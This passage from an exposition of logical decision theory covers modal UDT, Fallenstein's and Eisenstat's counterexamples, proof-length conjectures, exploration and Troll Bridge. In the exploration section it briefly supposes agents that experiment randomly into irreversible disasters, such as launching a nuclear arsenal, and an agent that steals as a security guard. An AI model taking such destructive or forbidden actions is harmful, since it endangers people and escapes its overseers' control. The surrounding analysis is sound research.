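No agent gets the worst outcome. To get it, an agent would have to take action 1 even though PA proves that the agent won't. PA would then have proved something false, which is impossible because PA is sound. So every agent that takes action 1 gets 10.

The simplest such agent is a program that returns 1 without any reasoning. For this agent a₁ is always true, so ¬a₁ is a contradiction and P₁ reduces to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so the program gets 10. But PA can't prove that the program gets 10, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

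### Why modal UDT takes action 2

Modal UDT looks for a proof of the best outcome first. If it considers action 1 before action 2, it asks the oracle about these implications in order, and stops at the first one that PA proves:

1. A = 1 → U = 10
2. A = 2 → U = 10
3. A = 1 → U = 5
4. A = 2 → U = 5

The last implication follows from the code of U, so the agent never gets as far as the worst outcome or its default action.

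Fallenstein uses Löb's theorem to show that PA proves the sentence A = 1 → □(A ≠ 1), or A₁ → □¬A₁ in the notation of provability logic. This sentence, which we'll call C, means that if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't. To apply Löb's theorem, we need to show in PA that if C is provable, then C is true. So suppose that PA proves C and the agent takes action 1.

1. U returns 0 if the agent takes action 1 and PA proves that it doesn't. Since PA proves C, it also proves A = 1 → U = 0.
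2. The agent took action 1, so its search stopped at an implication about action 1. PA therefore proves either A = 1 → U = 10 or A = 1 → U = 5.
3. U returns only one number, so PA can combine the results of lines 1 and 2 into a proof of A ≠ 1.

This is what C requires. The argument uses only the definitions of the agent and the universe, so PA can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, and therefore proves A = 1 → U = 0.

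If the agent took action 1, then by C, PA would prove that it doesn't. PA is sound, meaning it proves no false statements, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

The converse of C also holds for this agent. If PA proves A ≠ 1, it also proves the first implication on the list, and the agent takes action 1. So the agent takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that it doesn't. This is the equation a ↔ □¬a from Slepnev's tiny agent, and its solution is □⊥. *A primer on provability logic* adds that such solutions are unique even among sentences of full arithmetic, so the result applies to any program that PA proves to satisfy the equation.

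The chain of worlds confirms this.

| World | Does PA prove A ≠ 1? | Modal UDT's action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | action 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | action 2 | 5 |
| 2 and higher | no | action 2 | 5 |

At world 0, every boxed sentence holds, so the answer to the agent's first question is yes. The condition for the worst outcome also holds, so the agent gets 0. At world 1, the answer to the first question is no because of what happened at world 0, and the answer to the second is yes because the agent doesn't take action 2 at world 0. From world 2 upwards, the agent takes action 2 because of the fourth implication.

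A lemma in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* guarantees that an agent defined in provability logic settles on one action at all high enough worlds, whatever its opponent does at each world. Here Modal UDT settles at world 1, and it takes action 1 only at world 0, where it gets 0. The program that always returns 1 also gets 0 at world 0, but it gets 10 at every higher world. Modal UDT never takes action 1 at those worlds, so they don't affect its estimate of action 1.

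### Changing the order of checks

The three-step agent with an explicit chicken rule does no better. The table shows both orders.

| World | Agent that checks action 1 first | Agent that checks action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 by the rule, gets 0 | action 2 by the rule, gets 5 |
| 1 | action 2 by the rule, gets 5 | action 1 by the rule, gets 0 |
| 2 and higher | action 2 by comparison, gets 5 | action 2 by comparison, gets 5 |

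Checking action 2 first helps in Eisenstat's universe but makes no difference here. The rule makes an agent take action 1 only at a world where PA "proves" that it won't, and those are exactly the worlds where U gives action 1 a payoff of 0. Modal UDT also fails if it checks action 2 before action 1, and its actions and payoffs then match the right-hand column.

Without its second line, U would be the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, which all these agents solve. The second line never changes what any agent actually receives, but it makes these agents choose 5 over 10.

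### How to judge a choice from outside

Fallenstein asks whether this failure matters, given that proof-based agents also fail on other problems. The answer depends on what it means to say an agent could have done better.

In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein distinguishes an agent's reasoning about its own options from an outsider's judgement of what the agent should have done. An outsider can ask the *physical* question of whether a different program would have done better in the agent's place, or the *logical* question of whether the agent's own program would have done better had it returned something else. Fallenstein finds the physical question easier to analyse but thinks we really care about the logical one.

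The two questions can have different answers in what Fallenstein calls "evil" decision problems. Fallenstein formalised them from an argument by a LessWrong user called drnickbone. An evil problem works out what one particular decision theory would do in it, then rewards agents for doing something else. Here is one aimed at modal UDT:

```
U():
    B = the action that modal UDT takes in this universe
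    if A() = B, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The definition is circular, but the fixed point theorem guarantees that B exists. On the chain of worlds, modal UDT takes action 1 at world 0, action 2 at world 1, and action 1 from then on, so in reality B is action 1. Any agent that takes action 1, as modal UDT does, gets 5, and any agent that takes action 2, such as a program that always returns 2, gets 10. One can construct a similar problem for any decision theory in provability logic, so no such theory gets the best payoff in every problem, even among problems where the payoff depends only on the action.

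Modal UDT therefore fails this problem by the physical standard but not by the logical one. If modal UDT had returned 2, B would also have been 2, and the agent would still have received 5. PA can prove that modal UDT's action always equals B, so it proves that either action yields 5. Fallenstein considers this the right answer and therefore finds evil problems less troubling.

### When proofs give a clear answer

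To make the logical question precise, Fallenstein reuses modal UDT's own method for comparing actions. An action *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome, and PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. For each action there are three possibilities:

- **A clear answer.** The action leads to exactly one outcome.
- **Not enough counterfactuals.** PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action, so there is no model of PA in which to examine its consequences.
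- **Ambiguous counterfactuals.** The agent takes the action in some models, but these models disagree about the outcome.

The condition about untaken actions excludes spurious proofs, such as the proof that Soares and Fallenstein's program, which always returns Low, would get 3 by returning Med. By Fallenstein's definition, Med doesn't lead to anything, because PA proves that the program never returns it. Fallenstein thinks it is reasonable to give no answer here. If someone describes a universe only as a formula built from "true" and "false", the formula doesn't show which of those symbols stand for the agent's choice.

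Ambiguity explains why modal UDT falls back on its default action in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor relies on proofs in PA. On the chain of worlds, an agent that first considers taking one box gets $1,000,000 for doing so at world 0 and nothing at world 3, so the definition correctly assigns no outcome to taking one box.

Fallenstein's example of ambiguity is a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. Fallenstein writes that modal UDT can't prove anything about either action there and so takes its default. This isn't quite right for an agent that considers action 1 first. That agent takes action 1 at world 0, so PA can prove that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and the agent gets no reward. Action 1 has no provable outcome, because it goes unrewarded at world 0 but earns the reward at world 2. The agent therefore takes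 action 2 and gets nothing. Fallenstein's diagnosis still holds, because action 1 has no clear consequence and the definition captures this.

Fallenstein calls an agent and its universe *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. In such a pair, the agent chose optimally if no other action leads to a better outcome than the action it took. Modal UDT always meets this standard when the pair is fully informative. Suppose the best outcome that any action leads to is worth 5. If the agent's search stopped at a higher payoff, PA would have proved that some action yields it. PA doesn't rule out any action in a fully informative pair, so that action would lead to the higher payoff, contradicting the assumption. The search therefore stops at 5, and by soundness the agent gets 5.

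Fallenstein admits that this result is rather trivial, but it is useful because it separates the cases where we should expect modal UDT to do well from those where we shouldn't. When modal UDT does badly because an action has ambiguous consequences, the missing answer is a sign that we shouldn't expect optimality.

### A wrong answer without a warning

Fallenstein's problem has no such warning. PA proves that action 2 yields 5 and that action 1 yields 0. It doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 2, because the agent takes action 2 and PA is sound. It also doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1, because if it did, the agent would take action 1. The pair is fully informative, and by Fallenstein's standard the agent has chosen optimally, since 5 is more than 0.

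This is why Fallenstein regards the problem as more serious than the others. In the evil problem, modal UDT gets a low payoff, but PA's account of what would have happened seems right. When nothing is provable, there is no such account. In Fallenstein's problem, PA's account is definite but seems wrong, and an outsider who uses the same method to check the agent's choice repeats the agent's mistake.

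Another odd result is that the method gives a clear account of the agent that gets 5 but no account of the program that always returns 1, which gets 10. PA proves that this program doesn't take action 2, so there aren't enough counterfactuals for action 2. Action 1 yields 0 at world 0 and 10 at every other world, so its consequences are ambiguous.

Fallenstein also uses a wider standard, by which an agent is optimal if it actually gets the best outcome. This covers cases like the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, where modal UDT can take the ten while PA proves that it doesn't take the five. By this standard, the program that always returns 1 is optimal too, so two agents in the same universe both count as optimal even though one gets twice as much as the other.

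The defence that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows does a little better here than in Eisenstat's universe, because both orders of checks lead to the same conclusion. But the agent's ignorance of PA's soundness doesn't explain why it is certain that action 1 yields 0. Ignorance alone would leave the payoff undecided, as it does for the program that always returns 1, where PA can't prove whether the payoff is 10 or 0. PA can prove that modal UDT would get 0 because the proof uses facts about how modal UDT could come to take action 1.

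### Whether the problem is fair

Another defence is that the problem is unfair. In Newcomb's problem, U depends on the agent only by running it. Fallenstein's universe also depends on what PA can prove about the agent, and perhaps a decision theory shouldn't have to do well in a universe like that.

Fallenstein formalizes fairness as *extensionality*. A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, and *provably* extensional if this can be proved in provability logic. Newcomb's problem and the evil problem are both provably extensional, because the letters for the agent's action appear only outside boxes. The results showing that modal UDT gets the best payoff, given strong enough axioms, apply only to provably extensional problems.

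Fallenstein suspected that the problem wasn't provably extensional but didn't try to prove it. Two simple agents settle the question. One always takes action 1, and the other takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise.

| World | Always takes action 1 | Takes action 1 only if PA is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, gets 0 | action 2, gets 5 |
| 1 | action 1, gets 10 | action 1, gets 0 |
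| 2 and higher | action 1, gets 10 | action 1, gets 10 |

At world 1, both agents take action 1 but get different payoffs, so the problem is not provably extensional. But it is extensional in reality, where everyone who takes action 1 gets 10 and everyone who takes action 2 gets 5. The objection therefore has to be that an agent shouldn't have to handle a problem it can't prove to be fair, not that agents who act alike actually get different payoffs.

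This has some merit, because some problems about provability are impossible to do well on. Suppose one universe gives a good outcome only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another gives it only if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. In each universe, a program that always takes the right action succeeds, but no single decision theory in provability logic succeeds in both. Such a theory refers to its universe only inside boxes, and every boxed sentence holds at world 0, so at world 0 the theory takes the same action in both universes. If that is action 1, PA can't prove that the agent takes action 2 in the second universe, so the agent fails there. If it is action 2, the agent fails in the first universe for the same reason.

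Fallenstein's problem isn't impossible in this way. To get 10, an agent doesn't need PA to prove anything about what it does. It only needs PA not to prove that it avoids action 1, and this is guaranteed if it takes action 1. There is even a single rule that gets 10 both in this problem and in its mirror image, where the two actions swap roles:

1. If PA is inconsistent, take action 1.
2. Otherwise, take action 2 if PA proves that the payoff is 5 if PA is inconsistent.
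3. Otherwise, take action 1.

The rule uses world 0 to identify which action always pays 5, then takes the other one. In Fallenstein's problem, it takes action 1 at world 0 and gets 0, so PA has no proof of the kind described in step 2. The rule therefore takes action 1 at every higher world and gets 10. In the mirror image, action 1 pays 5 at world 0, so the rule takes action 2 at every higher world. It gets 0 at world 1 and 10 from world 2 onwards. The rule is contrived and wouldn't be a sensible way to make decisions in general, but it shows that a decision theory can do well in both problems.

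The fairness objection also fits poorly with the aims of UDT, which treats an agent's choice as settling what a reliable predictor predicts. A proof of A ≠ 1 would be a prediction that the agent won't take action 1. PA proves nothing false, so if choosing action 1 settles anything here, it settles that no such proof exists, and the payoff is then 10. Modal UDT concludes the opposite because it reasons from the action back to the proof that would have triggered it.

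Even if we accept the objection, it excuses only the agent's low payoff and doesn't explain why a method that is supposed to give no answer in unclear cases gives a wrong one here. Requiring a problem to be provably extensional before trusting the method wouldn't fix this, because Eisenstat's universe meets that requirement. Its code refers to PA's consistency, not to proofs about the agent. For an agent that checks action 1 first, that universe is also fully informative, and the method again counts choosing 5 over 10 as optimal.

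## Stronger axioms and shorter proofs as remedies

In Eisenstat's universe and in Fallenstein's problem, the agent rejects action 1 because of what happens in worlds where PA proves something false. Two remedies still let the agent reason by proof. One gives the agent stronger axioms, which exclude some of those worlds. The other compares the lengths of proofs, in the hope that bad counterfactuals have longer proofs than good ones.

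### What stronger axioms guarantee

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. All these theories are sound if PA is. PA rules out none of the worlds in the chain, PA+1 rules out world 0, and PA+n rules out every world below world n.

In Eisenstat's universe U, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent. Adding PA's consistency as an axiom is enough to solve the problem there. The resulting theory, PA+1, proves from the code of U alone that action 1 yields 10, so a version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+1 takes action 1 whichever action it considers first.

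Fallenstein proved that this works much more widely. For every provably extensional problem, where agents that act alike provably get the same outcome, there is some n such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+n, gets the best outcome that any agent could get. Any larger n also works. Fallenstein had already proved a version for agents with a limit on proof length, together with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares. The argument for agents with an oracle goes as follows:

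1. For each action, consider a program that always takes it, and write down the outcome this program really gets. This gives one true sentence of provability logic per action.
2. Each of these sentences is letterless and true, so it holds at all sufficiently high worlds. Some PA+n therefore proves all of them.
3. The problem is provably extensional, so PA+n also proves that if the agent takes an action, it gets what the program that always takes that action gets.
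4. The agent searches from the best outcome downwards, so it stops at the best attainable outcome at the latest. It can't stop at a better one, because PA+n is sound and the agent would then really get that outcome.

Fallenstein's first version added the sentences from step 1 as axioms, which meant tailoring the axioms to each problem. Step 2 makes this unnecessary, since a strong enough statement of consistency implies all of those sentences.

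The theorem doesn't provide one theory that works for every problem. In the evil problem aimed at modal UDT with PA, action 1 is the one that yields only 5 at every world from world 2 upwards, so an agent that uses PA+2 can prove that action 2 yields 10, and it takes action 2 and gets 10. But someone can design another evil problem that the agent using PA+2 will fail. The programmer has to choose the n in PA+n before knowing which problems the agent will face.

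### Fallenstein's problem in a stronger theory

The theorem doesn't cover Fallenstein's problem, because two agents can take the same action at world 1 of that problem and get different payoffs. In a provably extensional problem, the payoff at a world depends only on the world and the action taken there, and each action's payoff stays the same from some world upwards. The programmer can choose n high enough to exclude every world below that point. In Fallenstein's problem, the payoff for action 1 also depends on what the agent does at lower worlds, so changing the agent's axioms can change the payoffs.

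The table shows what happens when modal UDT uses PA+1, calculated from the definitions. The first two columns of results are for the original problem, where action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it. In the last column, action 1 yields 0 if PA+1 proves this.

| World | Original problem, action 1 considered first | Original problem, action 2 considered first | Adapted problem, action 1 considered first |
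|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, gets 0 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 0 |
| 1 | action 1, gets 10 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 0 |
| 2 | action 1, gets 10 | action 1, gets 0 | action 2, gets 5 |
| 3 and higher | action 1, gets 10 | action 2, gets 5 | action 2, gets 5 |

If the agent considers action 1 first, the extra axiom solves the original problem. Suppose PA proved that this agent doesn't take action 1. PA+1 would prove it too, along with the vacuous claim that action 1 yields 10. The agent checks that claim first, so it would take action 1. PA can formalize this reasoning, so PA would also prove that the agent takes action 1, and PA would be inconsistent. The extra axiom in PA+1 rules out that inconsistency, so PA+1 proves that action 1 really does yield 10.

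This argument fails if the agent considers action 2 first, because PA can't rule out that the agent stops at its first question and takes action 2. The agent then takes action 2 at worlds 0 and 1. At world 2 it takes action 1, but only because PA+1 "proves" there that it won't. PA "proves" the same thing at that world, so the payoff is 0, and the agent rejects action 1 at every higher world.

Adding more axioms doesn't help an agent that considers action 2 first. With PA+n, it takes action 2 at every world up to n and action 1 at world n + 1. Since it has taken action 2 at every lower world, PA "proves" at world n + 1 that it won't take action 1, and the payoff is again 0. The agent ends up with 5 however large n is.

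Fallenstein first writes that modal UDT fails this problem even with a stronger proof system, and later that the proof of failure works only for PA. The table supports the later remark for the order Fallenstein uses, which starts with action 1, but the earlier remark is correct for the opposite order.

The agent that uses PA+1 fails the adapted problem in the last column, whichever action it considers first. At world 1, PA+1 "proves" everything, so action 1 yields 0 there. World 1 is the lowest world that matters for what PA+1 proves, and this result is enough to make the agent reject action 1. An agent that uses PA+2 and considers action 1 first gets 10 in the adapted problem, but it fails if the universe refers to PA+2 instead of PA+1. Fallenstein notes that one can define such a problem for any of the stronger proof systems.

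The adapted problem also gives no warning, because PA+1 proves that action 1 yields 0 and that action 2 yields 5, and excludes neither action, so the problem is fully informative by PA+1's standard. With stronger axioms, the agent considers its untaken action at a higher world, but it still takes that action only in worlds where its own theory proves something false.

### Judging an implication by its shortest proof

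The idea of using proof length is older than either of these problems. The test that a reader proposed under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* rejects an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its premise or to prove its conclusion. Slepnev said he could defeat this test by altering the formal system.

Proof lengths depend heavily on the system. If someone adds a theorem of PA to its axioms, PA proves exactly the same sentences as before, but that theorem now has a one-line proof. Slepnev added that nobody knew how to reason formally about the order in which a system lists its proofs.

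The part of the test that concerns the conclusion is also questionable. Another reader thought an unconditional proof of the outcome was harmless. If a universe yields 5 whatever the agent does, the shortest proof that action 1 yields 5 may well not use action 1 as a premise, but its conclusion is still true.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

At a workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant proposed a different comparison. His conjecture concerns any two sentences φ and ψ:

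*If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.*

This conjecture compares the proof length of an implication with that of its rival, rather than with that of a proof that the premise is false. It gives the right answer in the ordinary 5-and-10 problem. Suppose the agent is a program without an oracle that runs for a long time and then takes the ten. PA has a short proof from the code of U that taking the five yields 5. PA also proves that taking the five doesn't yield 5, but only by tracing the agent's whole run to show that it never takes the five. The first proof is much shorter, so the first implication passes the conjecture's test.

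Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. After they looked for counterexamples and found none, they began to call it the "Trolljecture".

Garrabrant deliberately left three of its terms informal:

- He explained "legitimate counterfactual consequence" by example, since a definition would already solve many open problems. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", whether or not the speaker takes both.
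- "Much shorter" could mean half as long, until someone found a counterexample that required a more careful definition.
- He named no proof system. Otherwise, φ → ¬ψ might have no proof in the chosen system but a very short one in a stronger system, and that short proof might be the reason people reject ψ as a consequence.

The conjecture also gives only a sufficient condition. It doesn't say which counterfactuals hold when the two proofs have similar lengths.

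### A short proof of the wrong answer

Eisenstat first described a counterexample in a comment, then simplified it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The counterexample uses his universe and his simple agent, which takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Let φ be "A = 1" and ψ be "U = 0". To show that PA proves φ → ψ, suppose the agent takes action 1 but U is not 0.

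1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
3. PA can check that proof and work out what the agent does with it, so PA also proves A = 1.
4. If PA proved A = 1 → U = 0 as well, it would prove both U = 10 and U = 0. PA is consistent, so it doesn't prove this implication.
5. The supposition "A = 1 and U ≠ 0" is therefore consistent with PA.

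So if we add the supposition to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that does this is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means it proves A = 1 → U = 0.

PA has no proof of the rival implication, A = 1 → U ≠ 0, because at world 0 the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Since A = 1 → U = 0 does have a fairly short proof, the counterfactual "if the agent took action 1, it would get 0" is legitimate under the conjecture. So is "if the agent took action 1, PA would be inconsistent". But PA is consistent whatever the agent does, and the agent would get 10 by taking action 1.

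Eisenstat's post also gives a version in which the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n, which answers the objection that a proof can't be compared with one that doesn't exist. The argument above still works, and the length of the resulting proof grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, so doubling n adds only a roughly fixed amount. The rival implication, that action 1 yields 10, is now provable in PA too, because a proof can trace the agent's computation and show that it takes action 2. But every proof of that implication is longer than n, since the agent would have found a shorter one and taken action 1. Increasing n therefore widens the gap between the two proof lengths without limit.

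Slepnev objected that someone could rig the system to get the wrong answer. In Eisenstat's first version, the problem arises without any rigging, and choosing a better way to write proofs can't fix it, because the rival implication has no proof in any system equivalent to PA.

A defender of the conjecture could say that our intuitions are unreliable in such a strange case. One reader suggested, without much conviction, that the agent might consistently think that its free choice would cause PA to be inconsistent. Eisenstat trusts the intuition because step 2 of the argument is the backwards inference described earlier, from the action to the search that caused it. He contrasts this with a causal model, where supposing that a variable has a certain value means first cutting its links to its causes, so the supposition can change only the variable's effects. He concludes that logic doesn't yet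 have a good equivalent.

Fallenstein replied to Eisenstat's original comment with a second counterexample, the problem where the best action looks worst. In that problem, PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and does not prove that it yields 10, so the counterfactual that misleads the agent is legitimate under the conjecture.

Fallenstein also questioned a step in Eisenstat's original version, which used an agent with the chicken rule. The step seemed to need the assumption that PA is sound, which isn't available within PA. Eisenstat answered with the argument given earlier, that if PA proves the agent won't take the action it checks first, then PA is inconsistent.

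### Combining the two remedies

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by adding consistency axioms. Its author developed the idea with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. For a given set of axioms, let d(ψ) be the length of the shortest proof of ψ, or infinity if it has none. The value of ψ is then

ν(ψ) = d(¬ψ) / (d(ψ) + d(¬ψ)).

If the shortest proof of ψ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬ψ has 900, the value of ψ is 0.9. The definition is useful even when the axioms contradict each other, because they then prove every sentence, but some of the proofs are much longer than others.

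To find out what would happen if Eisenstat's agent took action 1, we add to PA the axioms that PA is consistent and that A = 1. These axioms are contradictory, because PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. But U = 10 has a very short proof, which needs only the code of U and the two added axioms. The shortest known proof of U = 0 is longer because it relies on Gödel's second theorem, so U = 10 gets a value near 1. According to the post, the same reasoning seems to work for Fallenstein's problem, though there could be a much shorter proof of U = 0.

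The revised conjecture is that, for large enough n, the correct counterfactuals are those with high values in PA+n. It is about an outsider's judgement of what an agent should have done, not how an agent that used these values would behave.

The definition also has a limitation, though its author isn't sure it is a fault. If a supposition leads to a contradiction in a few steps, every sentence has a fairly short proof from it, so no value comes close to 0 or 1. This seems right for some suppositions. A mathematician can say more about what would follow if a theorem with a very long proof were false than if an obvious falsehood were true. But mathematicians reasoned sensibly about sets for years before Russell found a short contradiction in their assumptions, and the values don't reflect this.

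Eisenstat then refuted a variant that assumes PA is sound, not just consistent. His counterexample, described in a comment on the revised conjecture, uses a sentence X that has no short proof or disproof. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes action a only if X has a short proof, so in reality it doesn't take action a.

Now suppose that it does. Then X has a short proof, so by soundness X is true and the payoff is 10. This argument is short, but any proof that the payoff is 0 must show that X is false or has no short proof, which takes much longer. So the payoff of 10 gets a high value even if X is false and action a would pay 0. According to an update to the original post, the version in that post fails too.

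One reader defended the verdict of 10, arguing that an agent sometimes has to reason from its action to mathematical facts to recognise related algorithms. This is a serious difficulty, because such recognition is one of the main attractions of UDT. But the reader conceded that the inference looks like the one that broke the original conjecture. It goes from the action to the proof that would have caused it, and then to the truth of X, which doesn't depend on the action. Eisenstat later said that his example wasn't deep, since it is easy to find statements that are hard to evaluate.

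*An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* tries to keep the idea behind the conjecture without relying on a particular proof system. Its method starts with a theory that contains only the supposition φ and draws sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely. It adds each sentence that is true of the ordinary natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. The probability of ψ is the chance that the finished theory implies ψ. Simple truths tend to enter the theory early, so a consequence with a simple proof should usually get a high probability.

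The post presents this as plausible but unproved, and the procedure as stated can't be computed, even approximately. It is also unclear what the procedure would imply about Eisenstat's universe. "PA is consistent" is a true sentence that the procedure might add, but so is each axiom that PA uses to prove that action 1 yields 0. The procedure can't add all of these sentences to a theory that already contains "A = 1", so the result would depend on which ones it drew first.

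*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market where simulated traders bet on them. In the original method, traders can cheaply distort probabilities conditional on a statement that the market prices as almost certainly false. The variant gives a sentence a low value if a short proof derives a contradiction from that sentence and the supposed statement.

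These values can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and for any three of them, the claim that one of the three will happen has a value of ½. The four such claims have a total value of 2, but any probability distribution would give them a total of 3, since each event appears in three of the claims. A trader who bought bets on all four claims at these values would be certain to gain 1. The variant therefore uses a looser kind of valuation, in which the value of "one of these events will happen" can be less than the sum of the events' separate values. This gives definite answers about impossible suppositions, but the answers still depend on how quickly one can refute a sentence, and Eisenstat's examples show that a wrong answer can be the harder one to refute.

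## Random exploration and the Troll Bridge problem

Stronger axioms and shorter proofs change what the agent can prove about an action it avoids. Another remedy is to make the agent explore, which means choosing at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise taking the action that looks best. Every action then has a positive probability. The random choices have no connection with the rest of the world, whereas the chicken rule gives the agent only cases in which its own logic proves something false.

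### How much exploration is enough

In the damage example, undamaged agents almost never take action 1, so nearly every agent that takes it is damaged, and the action looks very bad. Now suppose that all agents, damaged or not, explore at the same rate, and that an exploring agent flips a fair coin to choose between the two actions.

| | No exploration | Exploring 1% of the time | Exploring 10% of the time | Counting only choices made by the coin |
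|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of damage given action 1 | 0.989 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Score of action 1 | −89 | −5.2 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Score of action 2 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 4.9 |

If the agent explores 1% of the time, action 1 still scores lower, because the few damaged agents make up 15% of those that take it. The agent has to explore about 3.4% of the time before action 1 scores higher. It then starts taking action 1 deliberately, and the misleading correlation almost disappears. The required rate rises with the penalty for damage, and would be about 30% if the penalty were 1,000 instead of 100.

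The last column avoids this problem. The coin lands the same way whether or not the agent is damaged, so the probability of damage stays at 0.001 and both scores are correct. An agent that judges its actions using only its exploratory choices therefore gets the right answer at any exploration rate.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent that explores will eventually take a disastrous action if it makes many decisions. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) gives the examples of flying downward when already near the ground and launching a nuclear arsenal. It argues that an agent should experiment only when it expects the value of the information to exceed the loss from experimenting and sees no risk of irreversible harm. But it also notes that an agent wrongly convinced that every alternative leads to hell would never test that belief.

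### Copies and predictors

In 2011, a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested giving the agent a very low probability of acting at random. Slepnev replied that copies of the agent would then need correlated random variables, which isn't realistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two cooperating copies randomize independently, a copy that randomly defects usually gets 3 instead of 2. It learns that defecting gives a higher payoff, although both copies get only 1 when they both defect deliberately.

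The reader answered that the agent could reason as if every agent had a small, independent probability p of being replaced by a program that acts at random, and consider the limit as p approaches zero. The agent itself wouldn't need to act at random. Slepnev pointed out that Newcomb's problem calls the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. Replacing both calls together would solve the problem, but he thought that assumption was too strong, and he doubted that replacing them independently would work.

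A calculation supports his doubt. Suppose p is 1% and the agent normally takes both boxes. If it takes one box, something must have replaced the call that determines the act. The prediction is a separate draw, so it still has only a 0.5% chance of being "one box". On average, taking one box is worth $5,000 and taking both is worth $6,000. For an agent that normally takes one box, the figures are $995,000 and $996,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more however small p is, because replacing the calls independently makes the prediction independent of the act.

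This also limits the method in the last column of the table. In the earlier variant, where a predictor fines the agent 100 if it expects action 1, suppose the predictor can't foresee exploration. An agent that normally takes action 2 gets 5, but it gets 10 whenever it explores action 1, so it switches to action 1. The predictor then expects action 1 and fines the agent, which now gets −90. Exploring action 2 yields −95, so the agent never switches back.

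*Embedded Agency* gives a more familiar example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing may go well when it is a rare random act that the interviewer can't predict or doesn't think worth punishing, but an agent that planned to steal would not get the job.

If the agent could predict when it was about to explore, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* therefore suggests a rule that makes an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

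### Logical inductors that explore

Exploration is most useful to an agent that learns from a series of decisions and isn't logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the betting market mentioned earlier. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and traders who bet well gain more influence. The market, called a logical inductor, can estimate the output of a long computation before anyone finishes running it, so an agent can use it to estimate what its own actions would lead to.

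The simplest such agent conditions on each action and takes the one with the highest expected utility. *Two Major Obstacles* describes how this agent could go wrong in the 5-and-10 problem. One trader starts with most of the money and bets heavily that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten, so the agent takes the five. The market cancels a conditional bet when its condition is false, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

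A reader asked whether the market only needed to believe that every action had some minimum probability. The reply was that the trader loses money only if the agent really takes the ten sometimes. If the agent really explores, the bad bets fail, and it ends up taking the ten in all but a small share of rounds.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) disputes this example of a stubborn trader. Once a proof appears that taking the ten pays 10, buying shares in that statement carries no risk, so other traders can buy enough to overwhelm the stubborn trader despite its wealth. The post conjectures that the order in which proofs appear could push any logical inductor towards either bill. If so, these agents have a weakness similar to the one Benson-Tilsen found in agents with an oracle, whose choice depends on their search order.

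Exploration also causes trouble when an agent's reward depends on a prediction of its action. In another problem from *Two Major Obstacles*, the agent gets slightly more for taking the ten but much more for being predicted to take the five. The predictor is the agent's own inductor, which can't predict when the agent will explore. The prediction is therefore the same whichever bill an exploring agent takes, so taking the ten always earns more. The agent learns to take the ten and misses the larger reward.

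A comment under *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent could learn mostly by simulating the exploration of similar but simpler agents. This would help even in a problem the agent faces only once. The post's author replied that the standard version of these agents would still explore infinitely often, so learning from others wouldn't make them explore any less.

### The troll under the bridge

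Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that use either the chicken rule or exploration. Demski presents it in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead take a worse route through a stream.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent gets +10 if it crosses safely, −10 if the bridge blows up and 0 if it doesn't cross. These are the payoffs of Eisenstat's universe on a different scale, obtained by subtracting 5 from his 10, 0 and 5 and doubling the results.

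The agent takes the action for which PA proves the highest utility. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves T and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or 0. Together with T, this gives two different payoffs for crossing, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA then also proves, vacuously, that crossing yields 10. PA can check this proof and see that it would make the agent cross, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
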